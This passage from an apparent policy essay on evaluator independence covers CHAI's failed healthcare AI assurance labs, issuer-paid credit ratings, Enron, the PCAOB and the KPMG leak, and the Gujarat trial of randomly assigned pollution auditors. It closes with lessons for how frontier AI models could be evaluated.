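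About 1,800 organisations had joined CHAI by March 2024, more than 600 of them health systems, according to Reader (2024). Members included Google, Microsoft, Johns Hopkins University and the Mayo Clinic. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reports that Anderson expected about 30 laboratories to open that year and promised to publish their results. The laboratories would run the models on data from past patients, which is cheaper than a clinical trial at several hospitals. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, supported the plan because the agency lacked the staff to police the technology.

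John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board, thought major universities would probably host the laboratories. This alarmed start-ups, because universities develop AI, either alone or with large technology companies. Julie Yoo, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, pointed out that several of the proposed reviewers ran their own AI incubators and might have to judge direct competitors. Such a laboratory could judge a rival's product too harshly, favour standards that its own product already met, or learn how the rival's product worked.

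Yoo's firm invests in start-ups, so it had its own reasons to want lighter review, but the objection is sound. Halamka's own organisation, Mayo Clinic Platform, had conceded much the same point in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, which calls commercial laboratories run by large AI developers "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons". A university that sells AI has a similar conflict of interest.

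Anderson replied that small companies should join CHAI if they wanted a say, and that small rural health systems could run laboratories too. Halamka promised membership fees on a sliding scale. These offers would have made CHAI more representative, but they would not have stopped a laboratory from judging a competitor. A ban would have helped more. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and who would pay them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

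### Government support and its withdrawal

The health department's attitude to CHAI changed completely within two years. Under President Biden, Tazbaz and Tripathi sat on its board as non-voting members. Republican lawmakers warned the FDA in June 2024 against outsourcing its work to such a group, and both officials left the board the next month. The department kept promoting the idea, and in September its deputy secretary announced a national network of assurance laboratories. Anderson said he did not know what the announcement meant.

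CHAI met the Trump administration several times and thought relations were good. In October 2025 the new deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, published an article accusing CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They said they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. O'Neill also called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups into joining, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the criticism became public.

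CHAI never had legal power, and it described the laboratories as separate from any government regulatory process. But federal officials had sat on its board, written its founding proposal with its leaders and praised the plan in speeches, so a start-up could reasonably have concluded that it would need CHAI's approval.

The attack came too late to explain why the laboratories failed. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the plan had collapsed near the start of 2025. By his account, hospitals cared less about testing AI before they bought it than about keeping track of what they already used. One large hospital system was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. His explanation is believable, though it also suits him to present the change as a response to members' wishes. An executive who had worked with CHAI blamed it for promising specific products before its members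 had agreed on a goal.

No one had settled who would pay, which was probably part of the problem too. No law required companies to submit their products, and hospitals were free to buy untested ones. The AMA's Council could at least keep a drug out of JAMA's advertising pages, but CHAI had nothing similar to withhold.

One project did resemble the original plan. In May 2025 CHAI announced a partnership with BeeKeeper AI to test heart-failure algorithms from different vendors. Two medical schools, Icahn in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, supplied patient data, and BeeKeeper ran the algorithms on it in a secure system. Having a separate company run the test, rather than the hospitals that own the data, reduces the risk of bias against a rival, provided the company has no competing product.

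Most of the other firms that CHAI endorsed in 2025 sell software that helps hospitals manage their AI, which is different from independent testing. In February 2026 one of them said that CHAI had told these firms to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. CHAI now calls the arrangement a partner programme. In January 2026 CHAI was also promoting training courses and a public registry of "model cards", in which vendors describe their own products.

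## Auditors and credit rating agencies paid by the companies they assess

CHAI never settled who would pay its laboratories. In finance, companies have for decades paid accountants to audit their books and credit rating agencies to grade their bonds, so finance has the longest record of companies paying their own assessors. Charging companies seems to have raised bond ratings slightly, but it may also have given the agencies better information. Auditing failed badly at Enron, and in 2002 Congress created a public body to inspect auditors' work. Inspection has probably improved audits, although a leak of the inspectors' plans and, more recently, political pressure have raised doubts about the inspectors.

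### Charging the issuer

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D, for default. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging issuers, the companies selling the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) recounts one explanation, that photocopiers let subscribers pass ratings on cheaply to people who had not paid. Issuers also had good reason to pay, because regulators bar some insurers and savings institutions from holding bonds rated below BBB, so a poor rating shrinks the market for a bond. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value for most issues, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

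For four years, then, the same bond could carry a Moody's rating paid for by its issuer and an S&P rating that was not. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, Moody's ratings were higher on average than S&P's for the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

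S&P became more generous only on bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had a stronger need for a better grade. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

The effect was fairly small, and the evidence comes from one agency's switch fifty years ago. The comparison also depends on Moody's keeping its standards steady around 1974. More seriously, the design can show that ratings rose, but not that they became less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that they became more accurate, because an issuer with a contract has more reason to show the agency private information. After the switch, the agencies that charged issuers became relatively better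 at predicting defaults, and their more optimistic ratings tended to go to companies that later earned higher profits.

Both findings could be true, since a paying client can give an agency better information and also pressure it. But better information does not seem to explain all of the generous ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer agency relationships had higher ratings than otherwise similar companies, yet defaulted just as often. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate what it saw.

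Having investors pay for ratings again would not remove the conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants who rated companies for paying investors leaned towards the rating that suited the client's position. This bias was weaker when the company had more sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the result.

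### A third rating agency

Regulators and politicians often hoped that competition would improve ratings. Moody's and S&P dominated the market until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn compared how the two older agencies' ratings changed in industries where Fitch grew quickly and in industries where it grew slowly.

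Those ratings rose where Fitch gained market share, and they became a poorer guide to bond prices and defaults. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, companies that S&P rated below BBB were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated higher when Fitch's share of the industry was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Their preferred explanation is that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and competition reduces those profits. In the condition for honest reporting, a new rival lowers L, because reputation is worth less, and raises q, because the client can switch to another agency.

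Fitch might have grown fastest in industries that were already changing in ways that affected ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later growth from its market share in 1995, and the results held. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after a different adjustment for unobserved traits of each industry. Evidence from government bonds is mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after the agency DBRS did. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings improved when S&P began competing with an agency that had no rival, so adding a second evaluator may help even if adding a third does harm.

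Rating shopping, which Bolton and colleagues predicted, probably does not explain Becker and Milbourn's results. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. The agencies can rate these bonds without being hired because listed companies publish detailed accounts. To rate a complex mortgage security, however, an agency needs the issuer's private data, so the issuer can suppress a bad rating by refusing to buy it. Unreleased AI models resemble mortgage securities in this respect.

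The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Economists still disagree about how much of this failure came from the desire for fees and how much from an honest but mistaken belief that house prices would not fall nationwide.

### Enron's auditor

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it advice. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a risky client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a technical expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. The next month, after Enron complained about him, Andersen removed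 him from Enron matters.

In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

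Consulting had more than doubled the value of keeping Enron as a client, so many people reasonably blamed it. But Andersen would have had $25 million a year to protect even without the consulting. Bass's removal is more telling because it shows that Enron could influence which of Andersen's experts judged its accounts.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, days after another of Andersen's clients, the telephone company WorldCom, went bankrupt. The Act bars auditors from selling several other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. These restrictions are much stricter than CMS's new rule for hospital accreditors. But auditors may give a client tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand, and they may sell consulting to companies they do not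 audit.

The Act requires the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it to move off the client after five years. Rotation can break up friendships, but the firm may keep the client indefinitely, so it has the same fees to lose. The European Union has gone further since 2016 and generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, with extensions. The Act also requires a one-year gap before a member of the audit team can take a senior finance job at the client.

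The Act moved the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor from managers to an audit committee of independent directors. The company still chooses its auditor, but the directors are supposed to represent shareholders, who lose money when the accounts are false. This makes the committee better suited to choosing an auditor than the managers whose figures are under review. The same arrangement might work less well for AI, because most of the people a dangerous model could hurt own no shares in the developer.

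The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that informal talks with management still play a meaningful part in how they judge the auditor. The chairs also valued keeping the same audit team, which goes against the purpose of rotation. None of these remedies takes the choice of auditor away from the company entirely, as assigning auditors at random would.

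The Act's most important innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. The profession had largely done this work for itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and on brokers and dealers. The SEC (2026) set the levy at $306 million for 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million. An audit firm therefore cannot reduce the PCAOB's income by taking its business elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for frontier AI.

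### Whether inspection improved audits

Some of the best evidence on the effects of inspecting auditors comes from countries that refused to allow it. A foreign company with shares listed in the United States needs an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but China and several European countries refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that auditors subject to PCAOB inspection were more likely than those who weren't to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett later found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspection began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Both results are consistent with inspection improving audits, although countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways,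 and investors' greater trust doesn't show that the figures became more accurate.

The PCAOB's own statistics are harder to interpret. It inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and other firms at least once every three years. Inspectors examine parts of selected audits and record a "Part I.A" deficiency if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The accounts may still have been correct, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rates do not describe the average audit.

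In 2025 the PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits. The table shows the share with a Part I.A deficiency, as reported in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four (US firms) | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, over 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
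| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms inspected | 38% | 23% |

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies worth about 80 per cent of the American stock market. Their deficiency rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023 before falling, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The rise could mean that audits got worse, that inspectors became stricter or that they chose harder cases. The later fall could likewise reflect better audits, more lenient inspectors or easier cases.

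George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the latest fall is entirely real. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) he calculates that the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued, and puts the odds of so large a fall happening by chance at one in 14,000. He suspects the board may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, though he admits this is speculation. A firm has 30 days to contest a draft report before the board finalises it, and can then ask the SEC to review the findings. In 2025 all four firms' reports carried the same date, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. EY's rate also fell the most, and the PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work there.

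*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives figures for each firm. Inspectors found deficiencies in 50 of 255 Big Four audits in 2024 and in about 20 of 256 in 2025. EY's deficient audits fell from 18 to three, which accounts for half of the drop. The combined rate for the other three firms still fell from 17 to 9 per cent, so favours to EY could not explain all of the drop. The PCAOB's acting chairman had also said in 2025, before the new board arrived, that he expected the rates to fall again. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

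There was no comparable improvement abroad. Canada's audit regulator found significant problems in 23 per cent of the files it inspected in 2025, against 24 per cent in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2023 (CPAB, 2026). Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of regulators recorded slightly more audits with problems in 2025. The PCAOB's rate for foreign members of the global networks rose too. These firms share methods and software with the American ones, so new technology is a less convincing explanation for the American improvement. But their rate should also have fallen if the PCAOB had become lenient with everyone. Some of the American improvement is probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much while the draft reports remain secret.

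### The KPMG leak

KPMG had done badly in PCAOB inspections in the mid-2010s and wanted better results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, who brought confidential information about which of KPMG's audits the inspectors planned to examine. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee, joined KPMG soon afterwards. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on later lists through Holder. KPMG staff used the information to review the selected audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors came.

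In 2017, a KPMG partner who had learned of a planned inspection reported the scheme, and it ended. KPMG dismissed several senior partners. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018, and KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle this case and another about cheating on its internal training exams.

The leak undermined the purpose of back-checks. Suppose inspectors examine one audit in ten. If the firm does not know which, every audit has a 10 per cent chance of inspection. With the list, the firm can prepare those audits carefully, knowing the rest will not be inspected, and the results make it look better than it is. KPMG got the information without any audit client having to bribe anyone, because an inspector's knowledge was valuable to the firms under inspection and those firms were the natural place for an inspector to look for a better-paid job.

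### The PCAOB in 2026

The levy protects the PCAOB from audit firms but not from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had worked at EY for forty years before retiring in 2019, according to the SEC (2026). Most people who can judge a large audit learned how at a large audit firm, so his background does not prove bias. To reduce the risk of such bias, the Act allows only two accountants on the five-member board.

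The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million. The 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August 2026 the PCAOB announced that it would close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

Penalties have become rarer. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The SEC is hiring lawyers for its own group that pursues auditors, which might take over some of this work. One argument for the change is that the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until they end. The SEC's chief accountant has complained that audit firms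 drag cases out for this reason, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). The law also bars the PCAOB from publishing its inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control, Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. A good system can prevent many bad audits, and Canada's regulator partly credits its emphasis on quality management for more consistent audits there. But inspectors who concentrate on procedures could miss bad work that appears only in the audit files, much as TÜV's auditors missed PIP's industrial silicone. Fewer file inspections would also give the public less evidence of whether the systems work.

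### Reputation and liability

Auditors and rating agencies have long argued that nobody would pay for their opinions if those opinions were known to be unreliable. A Moody's executive said in 1995 that preserving its track record was "our bread and butter". On this view, the loss from being found unreliable is so large that the value of any one client hardly matters, and the threat of lawsuits makes that loss larger.

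Rating agencies do respond to scrutiny. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* finds that they became stricter with corporate bonds from about 2002, when accounting scandals had angered investors and regulators. By 2007 an equally sound investment-grade company received a rating 1.3 notches lower (a notch is a single step, such as from A to A−). But in those same years the agencies gave AAA ratings to the mortgage securities that later collapsed. Concern for their reputation seems to have kept the agencies strict about the ratings under scrutiny, but to have had much less effect on the new and profitable ones.

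Higher ratings can also attract business. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* finds that Moody's and Fitch earned larger fees and gained market share after they changed their rating scales, which gave their clients better ratings. This shows that issuers favour an agency that rates them more highly, though the agencies were not being rewarded for dishonesty, since they made the change openly.

Andersen's collapse is good evidence that a ruined reputation can destroy an auditor. It is also evidence that fear of ruin may not be enough to deter one, since the partners knew Enron was risky and kept it as a client. The threat may now be weaker because only four large firms are left, which gives the government reason to avoid destroying another. In 2005 it agreed not to prosecute KPMG over illegal tax shelters in return for $456 million and other commitments.

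Official penalties are usually much smaller. The SEC and the PCAOB together imposed $17.9 million on auditors in 2025, of which 93 per cent fell on foreign firms and individuals, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). That leaves about $1.3 million for American firms and individuals, a fortieth of what Enron alone paid Andersen in 2000. Private and government lawsuits can cost far more, but they take years, and by then investors have already suffered the losses. PwC paid $335 million in 2019 over its audits of Colonial Bank's parent company, which had failed in 2009, and S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 over mortgage ratings it had issued before the crisis.

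## The Gujarat experiment with randomly assigned pollution auditors

The American reforms after Enron left companies choosing their own auditors. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat took that choice away from industrial plants and assigned them pollution auditors at random. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the trial with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, over two years from 2009, and published the results in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2013. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to give a false pass, and the plants polluted less. This is probably the best direct evidence that an auditor's independence changes what it reports. But the trial changed several things at once, and chimney smoke is much easier to measure than most of what AI evaluators judge.

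### Auditors chosen by the plants

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering polluting plants to have private environmental audits, in addition to the state pollution board's inspections. 3ie funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the Gujarat experiment.

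Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the price and paid the auditor directly. Nobody verified the reports. An auditor who told the truth could expect little work from plants that exceeded pollution limits. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the readings, so some probably did not take them.

Manufacturers disliked the scheme too, and complained that it was useless, especially since the board had never acted on the reports. In 2010, during the experiment, the High Court ruled against the manufacturers and ordered the board to act on the auditors' findings, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

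### The new system

The trial included all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In each region, the researchers randomly assigned half the plants to the new system, and the rest stayed under the existing one.

Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then a little under $1,000, from a central pool. The fee was enough to cover the cost of measuring the pollution. A separate team rechecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' work, and in the second year the researchers added a bonus for accurate readings. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which all four economists belong, compares the two systems.

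After these changes, a plant could no longer reward a friendly auditor with more work or refuse to pay an unfriendly one. It could still offer a bribe, but the back-checks could expose an auditor who took one.

### How back-checks reveal lying

In an invented example, an auditor visits a textile mill and reports 140 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of gas from its chimney. The legal limit is 150, so the mill passes. Two weeks later a second team measures the same chimney and gets 260. The auditor's reading was 120 milligrams too low, and the mill has received a false pass.

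One case like this does not prove that the auditor lied, because the mill may have burned dirtier fuel on the second visit. But such differences should go both ways, so if the auditors are honest, the average difference between their readings and the back-checks should be close to zero over hundreds of readings. If the auditors' figures are consistently lower, something other than chance is responsible.

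Plants could cause an honest auditor's reading to be too low by running their filters only while the auditor is there. Comparing the two halves of the trial deals with much of this problem, because plants in the new system could do the same. If readings fall much further below actual emissions under the old system, the auditors are the more likely cause.

Back-checks also make some honest audits look like false passes, mostly at plants near the limit. If a plant's emissions vary evenly around the limit, any one reading has a 50 per cent chance of being below it, so two honest readings will show a pass followed by a failure a quarter of the time.

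### False passes and emissions

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59 per cent actually did. Plants broke the limits for other air and water pollutants less often. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings were false reports that a plant met the limit. An 80 per cent reduction would cut that share to about 6 per cent.

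The auditors' readings also bunched just below the legal limit, while the back-check readings did not. Careless measurement would have scattered the readings on both sides of the limit. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because the plant passes and the figure looks more believable than a very low one. In *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues conclude that letting plants choose and pay their auditors encouraged corruption.

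Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. They evidently knew how to take a proper reading, so incompetence cannot explain much of the misreporting.

Plants in the new system cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The researchers measured emissions separately from the audits, so the drop is not just a change in what auditors reported. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear from the board once it knew their true emissions.

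*Illustrating the obvious* (2015), a blog post, objects that the old system was so weak that almost any reform would have improved on it. This is partly right. Financial auditors who lie risk an inspection or a lawsuit, whereas Gujarat's auditors had little to fear, so the same reform would probably improve financial auditing less. But it was not obvious beforehand that false passes would fall by as much as 80 per cent, or that the plants would respond by polluting less.

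### Which change did the work?

The trial tested the changes together, so no group of plants had random assignment without back-checks, or the reverse. In the condition for honest reporting, random assignment lowers q and back-checks raise p, and either alone might have been enough.

The fee is a third possibility. It was higher, and it came from a pool instead of from the plant. If auditors had been inventing readings because the old fee did not cover the cost of a visit, a higher fee might have stopped this even if the plant had still been paying.

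The bonus began a year after the other changes, so its effect is slightly easier to separate from theirs. But auditors might have become more careful in the second year even without a bonus, because by then they had learned that the back-checks were real.

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines how auditors in the old market differed. Some fairly honest ones had survived, and a plant with low emissions might well prefer an auditor whom the board believed. This gives some support to the argument, familiar from finance, that a good reputation is worth money. But reputation did not keep the market as a whole honest, since auditors still passed most plants that broke the particulates limit.

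The trial also lasted only two years, and the auditors knew that outsiders were checking their work. Random assignment makes it harder to form the long relationships that Tirole thought sustained private deals, but over ten years the plants and auditors in one city might find ways to collude, for example through a shared consultant who arranges bribes.

### The regulator behind the auditors

Honest reports could reduce pollution only if plants expected the board to use them. The board had helped design the trial, and one of its senior officials, Hardik Shah, was an investigator. The High Court had also just ordered the board to follow up on the audits. A regulator that ignored its auditors might have received equally honest reports without any fall in emissions.

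Another trial by the same four economists shows that extra inspections do not always achieve much. They doubled how often the Gujarat board inspected a group of plants and had the board choose the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than others, according to results published in 2018. The board found fewer extreme polluters through the random visits than through the visits it chose itself, and it concentrated its efforts on extreme polluters.

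This does not contradict the audit trial, because random inspection determines which plants get a visit and random assignment of auditors determines only who makes it. A regulator can sensibly assign auditors at random and still send its own inspectors where it expects trouble. But the weak result from doubling inspections is a reason to be cautious about expecting a 28 per cent fall in pollution wherever audits become more honest.

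### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012. Because a court order required the audits, the High Court also had to approve the changes, which took effect only in January 2015. The table shows how much of the trial the reform kept.

| | Old system | Trial | Gujarat from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The board's software, at random |
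| Fee | Negotiated with the plant | 45,000 rupees from a central pool | Fixed in advance, at the plants' expense |
| On-site back-checks | None | 20 per cent | Still none in 2019 |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year | Not part of the approved changes |

The software also takes the choice away from officials, whom a plant might otherwise persuade to send a lenient auditor. The board was still using random allotment in April 2020, according to a notice on Simpliance, *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment Of Environment* (2020). One auditor in the scheme, ATIRA, tells customers that the board sets its charges and that the number of clients it receives depends partly on its quality and integrity. The prospect of more clients could motivate auditors somewhat as a bonus would, provided the board has a way to judge integrity.

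The 2012 plan included back-checks, in which academic experts would repeat the auditors' work, but in 2019 officials were still only reading through the reports. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of the existing auditors, might explain the delay.

The board was short of staff. The number of permits it had granted rose from 21,010 in March 2008 to 73,527 in March 2020, yet in 2018 the state government cut the board's posts from 728 to 505. These figures come from *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG).

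CAG also looked at the audit reports of 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19, after the reform. Only six reports calculated the total air pollution the plant had released, and five of them got it wrong because the auditors had not converted some readings into the right units. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures. CAG also found that some of the auditors' readings did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous meters, and it complained that the public could not see the reports. The state government replied that the law limits the concentration of pollution, not the total, but said it had told auditors to calculate the total and would consider publishing the reports.

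These findings usefully correct the accounts by 3ie and J-PAL, both of which had a part in the trial's success. They do not show that the auditors had gone back to lying. CAG does not say whether the auditors' readings were lower than the others or just different, and it has no comparable figures from before 2015. Gujarat's partial reform could have shown whether random assignment and fixed fees alone keep auditors honest, but the state dropped the back-checks, and without them nobody can repeat the trial's main measurement.

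### Other states and the national rules

The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered copying Gujarat but decided against it. Neither state had a body of auditors or a court order to build on, and in 2019 both still let plants certify their own compliance.

The national government went further in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued Environment Audit Rules that create a register of environmental auditors and require that auditors be randomly assigned to plants. The rules bar auditors from judging plants in which they have a financial interest or for which they have prepared an environmental impact assessment. If an auditor and a government inspector disagree, the inspector's report prevails.

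The rules are vaguer about the rest of the Gujarat package. They leave audit fees to later guidelines. They assign an agency to monitor auditors' performance, which could mean repeating readings on site or only checking paperwork. One clause lists audits that an auditor carries out "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the firm under audit, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the legal website Law and Other Things, criticises the rules for gaps on transparency and on who has authority over what.

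These details became more important in January 2026, when the government amended its guidelines on industrial permits. Private registered auditors can now visit plants and verify compliance, and operating permits no longer expire. Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden* reports that environmentalists fear private auditing could give industry free rein. The Gujarat trial suggests that this risk depends heavily on whether plants can choose their auditors and whether anyone repeats the readings.

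### Meters and published ratings

Three of the economists, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, later worked with Anant Sudarshan on a different approach in Surat, where factories had installed meters that send the board live readings of the particulates in their smoke. The researchers picked half of 344 factories with meters at random to join a market in pollution permits. J-PAL reports that these factories cut their emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with those under the ordinary rules. The meters make a regulator less dependent on an auditor's occasional visit, but somebody still has to check that they work and that the factory has not tampered with them.

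In the neighbouring state of Maharashtra, the same researchers tested public ratings. The regulator measures particulate emissions from large plants and rates each plant publicly from one to five stars. Early results suggested that a plant with a public rating was more likely to receive a legally actionable letter from the regulator. Publication may therefore put pressure on the regulator as well as the plant, which is an argument for releasing Gujarat's audit reports too.

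### When there is no agreed measurement

Evaluators of AI models have no equivalent of the legal limit of 150 milligrams, and no standard instrument for measuring danger. Random assignment can still work, because it removes the client's power over the evaluator whatever is being judged. But it requires several evaluators of about equal ability. Gujarat had an established group of pollution auditors, while few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone build a biological weapon. If one of them is much better than the others, a random draw will sometimes give a dangerous model to a weak evaluator. A regulator could reduce this risk by drawing only from organisations that have qualified to test for that danger.

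Paying evaluators a fixed fee from a pool also requires no agreed measurement, and there are proposals for such a pool for AI assessment. Gujarat's old prices show why the amount of the fee matters as well as its source. But a fixed fee rewards an evaluator for doing as little as possible, and in the trial the back-checks guarded against this.

Back-checks would only partly carry over to AI evaluation. In one respect a model is easier to recheck than a chimney, because the developer can keep an exact copy and a second team can run the same tests on it. Rerunning the tests would expose invented or altered results, but it would not show whether the tests were the right ones or whether the model has a dangerous ability that both teams missed. Two good teams may also honestly disagree about what a result means. Before treating a disagreement as a sign of bias, a regulator would need to find out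 how much honest evaluators usually differ, perhaps by asking several to assess the same model separately.

Random assignment could help a regulator detect bias even when nobody knows which individual reports are wrong. Suppose the regulator assigned evaluators at random to half of a large group of similar models and let developers choose evaluators for the other half. If the chosen evaluators gave clearly more favourable reports, the most likely reason would be that developers were picking lenient evaluators or putting pressure on them. This would be difficult to do with frontier models, because developers release far fewer of them in a year than the 473 plants in the Gujarat trial.

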